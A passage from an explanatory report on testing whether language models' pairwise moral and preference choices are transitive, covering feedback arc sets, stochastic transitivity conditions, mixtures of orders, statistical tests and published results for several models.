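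No known method is fast for every large tournament. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it, one whose running time grows only as a power of the number of items, would also give such algorithms for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none. According to *The Parameterized Complexity of Packing Arc-Disjoint Cycles in Tournaments* (2018), whether the problem is NP-hard for tournaments was a long-standing open question until Alon (2006) and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007), among others, settled it. Song, Yang and Zang (2026) note in *Tournament Ranking* that the problem has a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which means that for any percentage error a user chooses, some polynomial-time algorithm stays within it.

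The hardness result concerns the worst cases as sets grow, so it makes little difference to most moral choice sets. A set of seven or twenty vignettes is small enough to solve exactly. Larger sets are often easier than the worst cases, because a tournament that is nearly in order splits into groups, where every item in a higher group beats every item in a lower one. No cycle crosses between groups, so a researcher can solve each group separately. DeepSeek's set splits into two groups of three and a single item.

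For hundreds of items, researchers usually fall back on a heuristic, a quick method that gives a good order but not necessarily the best one. A common choice, published by Eades, Lin and Smyth in 1993, works as follows:

1. If an item beats everything that remains, put it in the next place from the top.
2. If an item loses to everything that remains, put it in the next place from the bottom.
3. If there is no such item, take the one with the largest number of wins minus losses and put it in the next place from the top.
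4. Remove the item and start again.

On Llama 4's five-triad set, the program first puts physical care at the bottom. Loyalty and emotional care then tie, with four wins and one loss each. Choosing loyalty can lead to the best order, which has two disagreements. If the program instead chooses emotional care, and then picks sanctity when sanctity and fairness tie, the order has four. Swapping neighbours whenever the lower item beats the upper one would remove the two extra disagreements.

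A heuristic therefore gives only an upper bound. If it finds an order with four disagreements, the minimum is four or less. For a lower bound, a researcher can count circular triads that have no choices in common, since each needs its own reversal. When the two bounds are equal, as they are at two for Llama 4, that number is the minimum. They aren't always equal, so a published count from a heuristic may make a model look less consistent than it is.

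### Weighting choices by their margin

Counting reversals gives a choice the model makes 51 per cent of the time the same weight as one it makes 99 per cent of the time. The weighted version instead adds up the margins of the reversed choices, where the margin is the probability of the likelier answer minus that of the other. Reversing a 51 per cent choice adds 0.02 to the total, and reversing a 99 per cent choice adds 0.98. The best order has the lowest total.

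This can change the result completely. Suppose the model makes the four-act choices above with these (invented) probabilities:

- D over A: 0.95
- B over C, B over D and C over D: 0.8 each
- A over B and A over C: 0.6 each

Without weights, the best order is A, B, C, D, which reverses only the choice of D over A. That choice has a weight of 0.9. With weights, the order B, C, D, A is better, because the two choices it reverses, A over B and A over C, have weights of only 0.2 each, or 0.4 in total, and act A moves from the worst of the four to the mildest.

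The weighted version is equivalent to Kemeny's rule, a voting method that picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over all ballots. Here each round of answers counts as a ballot. For each pair, the number of disagreements is at least the count of the less frequent answer, and it rises by the margin if the order reverses the more frequent answer. That minimum is the same for every order, so minimising the total number of disagreements means minimising the total margin of the reversed choices. In the example, an average of 2.35 of the six answers in a round disagree with the order A, B, C, D, and 1.85 disagree with B, C, D, A. The difference of 0.5 equals the difference between the total margins that the two orders reverse.

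Weighting the choices usually leaves a single best order, since two orders rarely reverse choices with exactly the same total weight. But if the researcher estimates the choice probabilities from a few repeats, a small difference between two totals may just be sampling error, and a new batch of answers could favour the other order.

Maas and colleagues wanted to go further by never reversing a choice that a person had made the same way in every repeat. Their method starts with these stable choices and adds whatever follows from them by transitivity. It then adds the remaining choices from the most to the least stable, overruling any that contradict the order built so far. With the probabilities above, it puts D over A first, then adds the three choices at 0.8, which gives the order B, C, D, A. If the stable choices form a cycle, the method stops. They think such a cycle may be genuine and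 that forcing an order on it may be inappropriate. This rule is sensible for moral choices too, although a language model may give the same answer every time simply because it favours whichever option comes first.

### Comparing the count with coin flips

For any order, either the order itself or its reverse agrees with at least half the choices. The minimum can therefore never exceed half of them, even for a model that answers at random. For seven items it never exceeds seven. Among all possible tournaments on seven items, the counts are:

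| Fewest reversals | Tournaments | Chance of this many or fewer from coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,040 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 58,800 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 278,880 | 16.3% |
| 3 or more | 1,754,432 | 100% |

The perfect order with one upset passes a test based on reversals at the 5 per cent level, with a p-value of 3 per cent. It fails the test based on circular triads because it has five of them, and any seven-item set with five fails. Computing both measures and reporting the better one is slightly dishonest, so researchers should choose the measure before they see the data. Llama 4's set fails both tests.

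Taken together, though, the moral choice sets are far from random. If the choices were coin flips, about ten of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets would be within two reversals of a perfect order, but all 60 were. Each model saw the same vignettes in two presentation orders, so the sets aren't independent, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

The benchmark changes with the number of items. *Dominant tournament families* (2020) cites a proof by Spencer that the minimum for n items is at most half the number of pairs minus a term that grows as n^1.5. Random-looking tournaments come close to this limit, so the share of coin-flip choices that must be reversed rises towards one half as the number of items grows. A share of 20 per cent would be unremarkable for coin flips over seven items, where it is about four reversals, but would be strong evidence of order over five hundred items.

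A sensible way to put sets of different sizes on one scale is to simulate coin-flip tournaments of the same size, take their average minimum, and calculate

1 − (observed minimum ÷ average coin-flip minimum)

The scaled count is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for coin flips. If some pairs are missing, the simulated tournaments should be missing the same ones. If the observed count comes from a heuristic, the researcher should use the same heuristic on the simulated tournaments, because it will probably overestimate both counts. The researcher should still report the raw count next to the scaled one, since only the raw count gives the number of answers that contradict the ranking.

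### Uses on language models

Recent studies have computed feedback arc sets for models' choices about less serious matters. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked which of two numbers, baby names or fictional cities a model preferred, using 50 wordings of the question and presenting each pair in both orders. It took a majority vote across the wordings and used the heuristic of Eades and colleagues to find a feedback arc set, which contained 17 per cent of the choices for numbers, 9 per cent for cities and 7 per cent for names.

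Individual wordings varied much more. With "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?", only 0.2 per cent of choices had to be reversed, compared with a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" Every wording required fewer reversals than 50 simulated tournaments with random arrows. The near-perfect score may not reflect much of a preference, because a question about which number to put first is easy to answer with a simple numerical rule. Similarly, one of the wordings for names made the model choose alphabetically almost every time.

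Blumer and colleagues counted the two presentations of a pair as separate choices, so their result includes position bias. If a model picks whichever option comes first, its two answers contradict each other and one must be reversed. A model that did this for a fifth of pairs would have at least 10 per cent of its choices in the feedback arc set, even if it ranked everything else perfectly. A researcher can separate position bias from cycles among the items by computing the measure within each presentation order.

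Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, used the same heuristic to clean up training data. Language model judges compared pairs of responses to each question, and when there were four responses, 5 to 9 per cent of questions produced a cycle. The researchers dropped the judgements that went against the heuristic's order and used the rest as rewards for training another model. With the larger of the two models they trained, this method came first on five of seven measures, though some of its leads were within the reported error.

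Their approach assumes that cycles come mainly from random error, so removing the contrary judgements brings the data closer to the truth. This assumption is contested for moral choices, since Chawla and colleagues attribute cycles to a mixture of different orders within one model. Even if the assumption is right, we can't tell from a lone circular triad which judgement was the error. Each response in the triad has one win and one loss against the other two, so the heuristic drops whichever judgement its tie-breaking rule selects.

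## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

A tournament has the same arrow from A to B whether the model picks A 51 per cent of the time or every time. Weighting the arrows by their margins records the difference, but only helps to choose the best order. To tell whether a consistent chooser could have produced the probabilities, a researcher needs conditions on the probabilities themselves.

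Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and suggested that "preference should be defined in a probabilistic fashion" (quoted in Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, *Transitivity of preferences*, 2011).

Write p(A,B) for the probability that the model picks A over B, so that p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B). Three conditions are in common use. Each applies when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, and each sets a minimum for p(A,C):

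- Weak stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) is at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: p(A,C) is at least the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C).

A choice set satisfies one of these conditions if the condition holds for every three items, in every order. Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, because a probability that is at least the larger of two others is also at least the smaller. Moderate implies weak, because the smaller of those two probabilities is at least one half.

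### Applying the conditions to three acts

Let A be a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, B a boy throwing rocks at cows, and C a student copying a classmate's answers. Suppose p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(A,C) = 0.7. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The triple satisfies the weak condition because 0.7 is above 0.5, and the moderate condition because 0.7 is above 0.6. It fails the strong condition, which requires p(A,C) to be at least 0.9.

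But failing the strong condition does not imply a preference cycle. In this example, the model usually picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which gives the order A, B, C. It is less decisive between the traps and the copying than between the traps and the rocks, which could easily happen if two acts of cruelty to animals are easier to compare with each other than with cheating.

The triple (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) fails the weak condition and is a cycle, since the model picks C over A 60 per cent of the time.

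One triple is not much of a test. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, calculates that three probabilities chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 satisfy the weak condition 75 per cent of the time. They satisfy the moderate condition half the time and the strong condition a quarter of the time. With seven items, the weak condition is much harder to satisfy by chance, because it depends only on the directions of the arrows, and very few tournaments on seven items are transitive.

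### The weak condition and a single order

The weak condition rules out cycles among the majority choices. If no pair splits evenly, it holds exactly when some ranking of the acts agrees with every majority choice, and an evaluator can then publish that ranking. The ranking does not show how decisive the model is, since the majority choices could all have probability 0.51 or all 0.99. A model that flips a fair coin for every pair satisfies even the strong condition, because all its probabilities are 0.5. Wasson and colleagues test for decisiveness separately, by checking whether the choice on every pair follows a single order at least 90 per cent of the time.

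Exact ties can make a set of choices fail the weak condition. Suppose p(A,B) and p(A,C) are both 0.5 and p(B,C) is 0.7. C is level with A, and A is level with B, so the condition requires C to be at least level with B, but the model picks C over B only 30 per cent of the time. Si points out that lowering both 0.5 values to 0.49 would satisfy the condition. Wasson and colleagues also define a weak utility model, which requires only an order that each choice follows at least half the time. The tied choices meet this requirement with the order B, C, A. Exact ties are probably rare when researchers read probabilities from tokens, but ten-ten splits are common when they repeat each question twenty times.

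### Single-scale models and the strong condition

In a single-scale model, every item has one score. To choose between two items, the model adds random noise to each score and picks the item with the higher total. The noise is independent for each item and always comes from the same distribution.

The Bradley–Terry model is the best-known example. If the scores of A and B are a and b, then

p(A,B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

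The odds of A over B, meaning p(A,B) divided by p(B,A), are eᵃ⁻ᵇ. Since a − c = (a − b) + (b − c), the odds multiply:

odds(A,C) = odds(A,B) × odds(B,C)

When p(A,B) and p(B,C) are at least one half, both odds on the right are at least 1, so their product is at least as large as either. This makes p(A,C) at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C), which is the strong condition. Bradley–Terry also predicts an exact value for p(A,C). Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 mean odds of 9 and 1.5, which multiply to 13.5, so p(A,C) should be about 0.93. In the example with the traps it was 0.7.

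The other single-scale models satisfy the strong condition for a similar reason. The choice probability depends only on the gap between two scores and never falls as the gap widens, and the A–C gap is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps. A real violation, as opposed to sampling error, therefore rules out every single-scale model, whatever the noise distribution.

Satisfying the condition doesn't establish a single-scale model, though. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, note that models based on score gaps form only a sub-class of those that satisfy it. Suppose four acts have these probabilities:

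- p(A,B) = 0.7, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(C,D) = 0.6
- p(A,C) = 0.75 and p(B,D) = 0.8
- p(A,D) = 0.9

Every triple satisfies the strong condition. In a single-scale model, the gap between A and B would have to be wider than the gap between C and D, because 0.7 is larger than 0.6. Adding the gap between B and C to both makes the gap between A and C wider than the gap between B and D. So p(A,C) should be at least p(B,D), but it is smaller.

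The strong condition does let a researcher compare two acts by comparing each with a third. If the model picks B over C at least half the time, it must pick B over any other act at least as often as it picks C over that act. The example with the traps violates this. The model picks the rocks over the copying 60 per cent of the time, but it picks the rocks over the traps only 10 per cent of the time and the copying over the traps 30 per cent of the time. Someone who compared every act with the traps alone would conclude that the model considers copying worse than throwing rocks.

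### The moderate condition and difficult comparisons

A language model can have one score per act even if some pairs are harder to compare than others. In a moderate utility model, the choice probability depends on the gap between the two items' scores divided by the difficulty of comparing them. The difficulty must behave like a distance, so the difficulty of comparing A with C is at most the difficulty of comparing A with B plus the difficulty of comparing B with C. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, proved that moderate stochastic transitivity is this model's only testable implication.

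Scores of 1.7 for the traps, 0.6 for the rocks and 0 for the copying reproduce the earlier triple, using the same curve as Bradley–Terry to turn each ratio into a probability:

| Pair | Score gap | Difficulty | Gap ÷ difficulty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traps over rocks | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Rocks over copying | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Traps over copying | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

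The gap in the last row is the sum of the other two gaps, and the difficulty is at most the sum of the other two difficulties. The last ratio of gap to difficulty is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios, and the same holds for the probabilities. The exact equivalence needs a slightly stricter condition, under which p(A,C) can equal the smaller of the other two probabilities only if all three are equal. Si notes that if the difficulties don't have to behave like distances, the result is a weak utility model, which guarantees only the weak condition.

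### A mixture of several orders

If noise or difficulty is the explanation, the model still has one underlying order. Chawla and colleagues consider the possibility that a model has several. They argue that language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many annotators who may apply different values to the same comparison.

In a mixture of orders, the model draws a complete order at random for each question and answers according to it. One order might put cruelty above disloyalty, and another might reverse them. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) formally defines p(A,B) as the total probability of the orders that put A above B.

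Every mixture satisfies the triangle inequality:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

The inequality holds for any single order, where each probability is 1 if the order agrees with that choice and 0 if it doesn't. If the order puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the left side is at most 1. With a mix of orders, the left side is a weighted average of these values, so it can't exceed 1 either.

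The cycle (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) satisfies the inequality, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. It also satisfies the versions with the three items rearranged. These four orders produce it:

| Order | Weight | A above B | B above C | A above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | no | yes | no |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | no | no | no |
| Total weight of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

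The first three orders are those in Condorcet's 1785 voting paradox. If three voters each hold one of them, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every voter has a consistent order, but the majority preferences form a cycle. According to Chawla and colleagues, Ramon Llull had already noticed this effect in the thirteenth century, in his work on church elections. In a language model, the orders would take the place of the voters.

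With equal weights, Condorcet's orders give each choice in the loop a probability of 2/3. No mixture of transitive orders can raise all three probabilities above 2/3. If the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A 70 per cent of the time each, the left side of the inequality is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of transitive orders can produce these choice probabilities.

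A choice set can also satisfy the weak condition without being a mixture. Si gives the example (0.9, 0.9, 0.6). If this were a mixture, at most 10 per cent of the orders that the model draws could put B above A, and at most 10 per cent could put C above B, so at least 80 per cent would have to put A above C, but p(A,C) is only 0.6. Wasson and colleagues give the example (1, 1, 0.5), which isn't a mixture either, because every order would have to put A above B and B above C, making p(A,C) equal to 1. Their example satisfies the weak utility model with the order A, B, C, but the exact tie between A and C makes it fail the weak condition when the items are taken in the order C, A, B. If 0.5 is changed to 0.51, it passes the weak condition and still isn't a mixture.

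The weak condition and the mixture are therefore independent, as these triples show:

| p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1, 1, 0.51 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | no | no | no | no |

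Either a single order with one difficult comparison or a mixture of orders could produce the second row, and the probabilities aren't enough to tell which. Si describes the same ambiguity in people's choices of snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent. In this experiment and another on image similarity, Si found that differences in taste explained the data better than difficult comparisons did. But those data pooled the choices of many people, who would be expected to differ, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a single language model's choices reflect several orders.

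The share of cyclic rounds also depends on how long the model keeps an order. Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) describes the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues as assuming a random draw for each choice. A model that draws one of Condorcet's three orders anew for every question will produce cycles in a third of its rounds, while a model that keeps one order for the whole round will produce none. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to look at complete rounds of answers to tell them apart.

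### Why triangle inequalities stop being enough

The triangle inequalities test three items at a time. They ensure that some mixture fits each triple, but there may be no single mixture that fits them all. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) states that the triangle inequalities, together with the basic rules of probability, fully describe the mixtures only for five items or fewer.

The problem appears in a case with six items, three serious acts (A, B and C) and three milder ones (a, b and c). The model always picks a serious act over a milder one with a different letter. For example, it always picks A over b and c. In every other pair, it picks each act with probability 1/2. These choice probabilities satisfy all the triangle inequalities.

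Suppose the model draws an order that puts a above A. That order must also put B above a and A above b, so it runs B, a, A, b and has B above b. By the same reasoning, it has C above c. So an order can put at most one of the milder acts above its partner. But the coin flips require each of the three to be above its partner half the time, an average of 1.5 per order, so no mixture of orders can produce these choices.

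Mathematicians call the inequality that detects this case a fence inequality. To describe all such inequalities, they treat each complete order as a point with one coordinate per pair, equal to 0 or 1. The mixtures fill the solid with these points as its corners, called the linear ordering polytope, and each inequality needed to describe it corresponds to one of its faces. With eight items, the solid has 40,320 corners and at least 488,602,996 faces. Davis-Stober and colleagues knew of no complete list of faces for more than seven items, and they doubted that a manageable list exists for every number of items, because finding the best order for weighted choices is NP-hard.

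A researcher can avoid the list by searching for the weights directly. For seven items, Wasson and colleagues used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to check whether any weights on the 5,040 orders reproduce the model's 21 choice probabilities. For larger sets, Davis-Stober and colleagues found a more compact method that represents orders as paths through a network.

Once there are seven items, choices can satisfy even the strong condition when no mixture of orders can produce them. In Si's example of this, the items stand in a row, and the model picks the earlier of two items just over half the time when they are one or two places apart, and almost always when they are further apart.

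The geometry also matters when researchers average a model's probabilities over several prompts. The average of two mixtures is always a mixture, but the average of two triples that satisfy the weak condition may violate it. Wasson and colleagues give the triples (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0), each of which fits a single order. Their average, (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), is a cycle.

### Two meanings of "random utility model"

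These papers use "random utility" for two different kinds of model. Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" for what this report calls a single-scale model. Wasson and colleagues call the mixture of orders the "general random utility model", and Si also uses "random utility" for mixtures. Song and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "mixture model of transitive preference".

In both uses, each item's utility varies at random and the model picks the item with the higher utility at that moment. A single-scale model requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed across items. The general version allows any joint distribution, so the noise in one item's utility can depend on the noise in another's, and any order can occur with any frequency. Single-scale models are therefore a special case of mixtures of orders, and most mixtures fall outside it.

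The cycle (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) is impossible under a random utility model as Chawla and colleagues define it, but possible as Wasson and colleagues define it. A reader who sees that a language model "violates random utility" therefore needs to check whether the paper assumes independent, identically distributed noise.

### Which condition should a coherent moral chooser meet?

*Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"* (Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, 2015) describes two views of why a chooser's answers vary. Under the weak condition, the chooser has one order, and answers that depart from it are errors. Under the mixture, the answers vary because the chooser has several orders and changes which one it applies.

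The classic argument for a single order is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will accept a series of trades, paying a little each time, and end up with the original item and less money. This argument is weaker against choosers whose answers vary, and it supports decisiveness at least as much as it supports the weak condition. Offered each trade in the loop once, a model that accepts each with probability 0.6 would accept all three about 22 per cent of the time. A model with the triple (0.7, 0.7, 0.8), which satisfies even the strong condition, would still do so about 10 per cent of the time.

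A better argument for a single order is that similar cases should get similar answers. If a model helps to rank complaints by seriousness, the result shouldn't depend on which moral order it happened to use. Wasson and colleagues suggest that one consistently applied order may be the right target in high-stakes settings governed by protocol.

One reason to allow several orders is that moral dilemmas often have more than one defensible answer. Wasson and colleagues cite a proposal by Haas and others that models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, and they suggest using the mixture to measure this. On this view, a cycle of majorities needn't be incoherent, since a mixture of consistent orders can produce one. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Regenwetter and colleagues, similarly reports that data from many studies designed to elicit intransitive choices from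 people are consistent with a mixture of transitive orders.

But satisfying the mixture model is weak evidence of moral pluralism. The test checks only that suitable weights exist, and it accepts any order, including ones that nobody would defend. A model that flips a coin for every pair passes, because giving all orders equal weight produces the same probabilities. The probabilities also don't reveal which orders the model uses. For example, the cycle (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) also results from giving Condorcet's three orders a weight of 4/15 each and their reverses 1/15 each. As Chawla and colleagues observe, a user receives only one sampled response. With such a model, that response may follow an order the user doesn't share.

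## Testing weak stochastic transitivity on moral choices

If a researcher knew a model's exact choice probabilities, they could check the weak condition by comparing each one with one half. Sampled answers give only estimates, and an estimate of a probability near one half can easily fall on the wrong side of it. Suppose a model has a perfect order over seven acts and follows it 60 per cent of the time on every pair. A researcher who asks each question 21 times and takes the majority answer will get about 17 per cent of the arrows wrong. The result will contain about five circular triads on average, although the true probabilities contain none.

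The traditional remedy is to assume that weak stochastic transitivity holds and test whether the answers contradict it strongly enough to reject it. This reduces the risk of wrongly calling a consistent model inconsistent, but passing the test is only weak evidence that the condition holds. With three acts and one answer per pair, no model can fail, because answering by coin flip satisfies the condition and still produces a cycle a quarter of the time, so a single cycle is never strong evidence against it.

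### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the same data, so it can favour either one. Song and colleagues compared the weak condition with an unconstrained model, which allows any choice probabilities at all, including cycles. The calculation has three steps:

1. Treat every combination of choice probabilities as equally likely and find the share that satisfies the weak condition. For three acts it is 75 per cent.
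2. Update the probabilities using the model's answers and find the share again.
3. Divide the second share by the first.

Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 14 answers out of 20. For each choice, there is a 96 per cent chance that the true probability is above one half, and there is an 89 per cent chance that all three are. The probability that the weak condition holds is therefore about 11 per cent, and the Bayes factor is 0.11 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.15. Song and colleagues follow a convention in which a Bayes factor below 0.316 is substantial evidence against the condition, one above 3.16 is substantial evidence for it, and anything in between is inconclusive.

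Suppose the answers are just as lopsided but follow the order A, B, C. The share rises from 75 to 96 per cent, and the Bayes factor is only 1.28. With three acts, the Bayes factor can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, however many repeats the researcher collects, because the condition excludes so little to begin with. Larger sets can provide substantial support, since the maximum is about 8.5 for five acts and over 400 for seven.

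Song and colleagues used this method on ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which chose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. They used five sets of five gambles, each written in six ways. For each combination of model, set and wording, they calculated one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and one for a mixture of orders. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

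These results are weaker evidence of orderly preferences than they look, because Song and colleagues combined the two presentation orders before testing. A model that always picked the first gamble would choose each gamble in a pair ten times. Its Bayes factor would be exactly 1 for the weak condition but nearly 20 for the mixture, because the mixture allows only about 5 per cent of all possible probabilities for five items, and even splits lie in the middle of that region. Song and colleagues found that the mixture was usually the best-supported model and considered this notable given its stricter constraints. But a Bayes factor is higher for a stricter model when the data meet its constraints, so some of that support may have come from position bias or indifference.

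### A test that starts from intransitivity

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the hypotheses of the traditional test. Its null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting the null is positive evidence that transitivity holds.

For three acts, take the share of answers favouring A over B, the share favouring B over C, and the share favouring C over A. If all three are above one half, they form a loop, and if all three are below it, they form the opposite loop. The evidence that a share r really differs from one half, after n repeats, is

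E(r) = 2n × [r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2 − 2r)]

This is zero for an even split and grows as the split becomes more lopsided. The test then works as follows:

1. To measure the evidence against the first loop, add up E for every share below one half.
2. To measure the evidence against the opposite loop, add up E for every share above one half.
3. Keep the smaller total, which belongs to the loop that the answers contradict least.
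4. Do the same for every triad in the choice set. The smallest result is the test statistic.

If the statistic is above 4.23, the researcher can conclude at the 5 per cent level that the weak condition holds.

Suppose the answers favor the order A, B, C by 14 to 6 on each pair. The three shares are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, and E is 3.29 for each. The total is 3.29 against the first loop and 6.58 against the second. The statistic is the smaller total, 3.29, so the test does not confirm transitivity. Splits of 15 to 5 would give 5.23, which is enough to confirm it.

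The critical value comes from the violation of weak stochastic transitivity that is hardest to distinguish from an order. In this case, the model is evenly split between A and B and between B and C, but always picks C over A. Chance can tilt the two even pairs so that the answers look ordered. With many repeats, the probability of wrongly accepting the answers as ordered is ½P(χ²₁ > c) + ¼P(χ²₂ > c), where the subscripts are degrees of freedom, and it equals 5 per cent when c is 4.23. The same value works for any number of items, because the test wrongly passes a choice set only if every triad passes, including the one that violates the condition. Adding triads therefore can't make this error more likely.

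In a larger set whose majorities follow an order, the formula is less strict for neighbours than for other pairs. Any two items with at least one other between them must reach 4.23 on their own, while two successive pairs of neighbours only need to reach it together. This makes sense because reversing one pair of neighbours only produces a different order. With seven acts and twenty repeats, 15 of the 21 pairs would each need a split of at least 15 to 5.

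The test needs a lot of data when a model's choices on a pair are almost evenly split. A pair that splits 60 to 40 needs about 105 repeats to reach 4.23, and one that splits 55 to 45 needs about 420. In Toyoda's simulations, which used 100 to 900 repeats and up to 15 items, the rate of false confirmations in the hardest case stayed close to 5 per cent. An earlier procedure by Haddenhorst and colleagues (2021) often detected weak orders better, but it assumes that no pair is close to even. When Toyoda simulated two exactly even pairs, the earlier procedure's error rate went well above 5 per cent and kept rising as the repeats increased.

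Toyoda's test assumes that all answers are independent and that every pair has the same number of repeats. It therefore doesn't suit designs that keep earlier answers in the conversation, and it can't yet handle missing pairs. Failing to confirm transitivity also isn't evidence of a cycle. A model that chooses either option with equal probability in every pair satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but the test will hardly ever confirm that it does. No study seems to have applied the test to moral choices yet.

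### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues read each choice probability from the model's first token, which avoided sampling error. This let them check weak stochastic transitivity directly, without a significance test.

Their seven principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people give different weights to a few distinct moral values. The researchers sorted the vignettes into six blocks, from the most severe violations to the mildest, with one vignette per principle in each block. Every model judged all 21 pairs in a block twice, the second time with the vignettes' positions swapped. Five models, six blocks and two presentation orders give 60 choice sets and 1,260 choice probabilities. The design follows *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025), a study of people in which all 28 participants' choices were consistent with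 both weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of preference orders.

The language models did much worse. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak condition, 8 followed a single order with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and 13 fitted a mixture of orders. The table gives the number of sets out of 12 that passed each test, with the circular triads added up from the researchers' list:

| Model | Weak condition | Every choice at 0.9 or above | Mixture of orders | Circular triads (of 420) |
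|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All five | 36 | 8 | 13 | 39 (of 2,100) |

GPT-5.2 was the only model whose choices often followed a consistent order decisively. DeepSeek's choices followed an order nearly as often, but in every set it made at least one choice with a probability below 90 per cent.

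Severity doesn't explain the failures. From the most severe block to the mildest, the number of sets that failed the weak condition was 3, 8, 4, 2, 2 and 5 out of ten. The second block had the most failures, largely because of one circular triad. It consisted of the staff member interrupting the mayor, the boy comparing a woman to her bulldog and the general refusing to buy American products, and it appeared in five sets, from three different models. The two presentations of a block to one model aren't independent, but this much agreement is hard to attribute to chance. Something about those three vignettes probably makes them difficult to rank.

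All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also passed the weak condition, so none of the 24 sets with cycles fitted a mixture. A mixture of transitive orders can produce a majority cycle, as Condorcet's voters show, but a mixture alone can't explain any of these cycles. Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture that combines several Bradley–Terry models with some random choice. This is a special case of a mixture of orders, so it doesn't fit the sets with cycles exactly either.

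But a mixture of orders might closely fit some of the sets that failed, because the test is very strict. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99, and A over C with probability 0.97. The triangle inequality gives 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, just over the limit of 1, so the model fails even though it almost always follows a single order. At least three of the sets that failed the mixture test had every choice at 0.9 or above, and in those sets no triangle inequality can be exceeded by more than 0.1. The paper leaves a blank where it should give the test's numerical tolerance, and it doesn't report how far the failing sets were from passing.

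### Why 1.9 per cent of triads and 40 per cent of sets are both right

The 39 circular triads are 1.9 per cent of the 2,100 triads, but 40 per cent of the sets failed. The researchers report only the second figure. The failure rate is much higher because each set contains 35 triads and fails if even one is circular. If circular triads occurred at random at a rate of 1.9 per cent, about 48 per cent of sets would contain at least one. The actual figure is a little lower because the circular triads cluster in a few sets, such as the Llama 4 set that has five.

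The lower figure is how often the model's likelier answers form a loop among three acts picked at random from one set, about one time in 54. The higher figure matters to someone who wants to rank all seven acts, because 24 of the 60 sets don't allow a complete ranking. Calling these models "98 per cent transitive" in support of a published ranking would be misleading, and so would saying that their moral choices are cyclic 40 per cent of the time.

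By either measure, the models' choices are far more ordered than coin flips, but that order doesn't have to come from the moral content of the vignettes.

### What happened when the vignettes changed places

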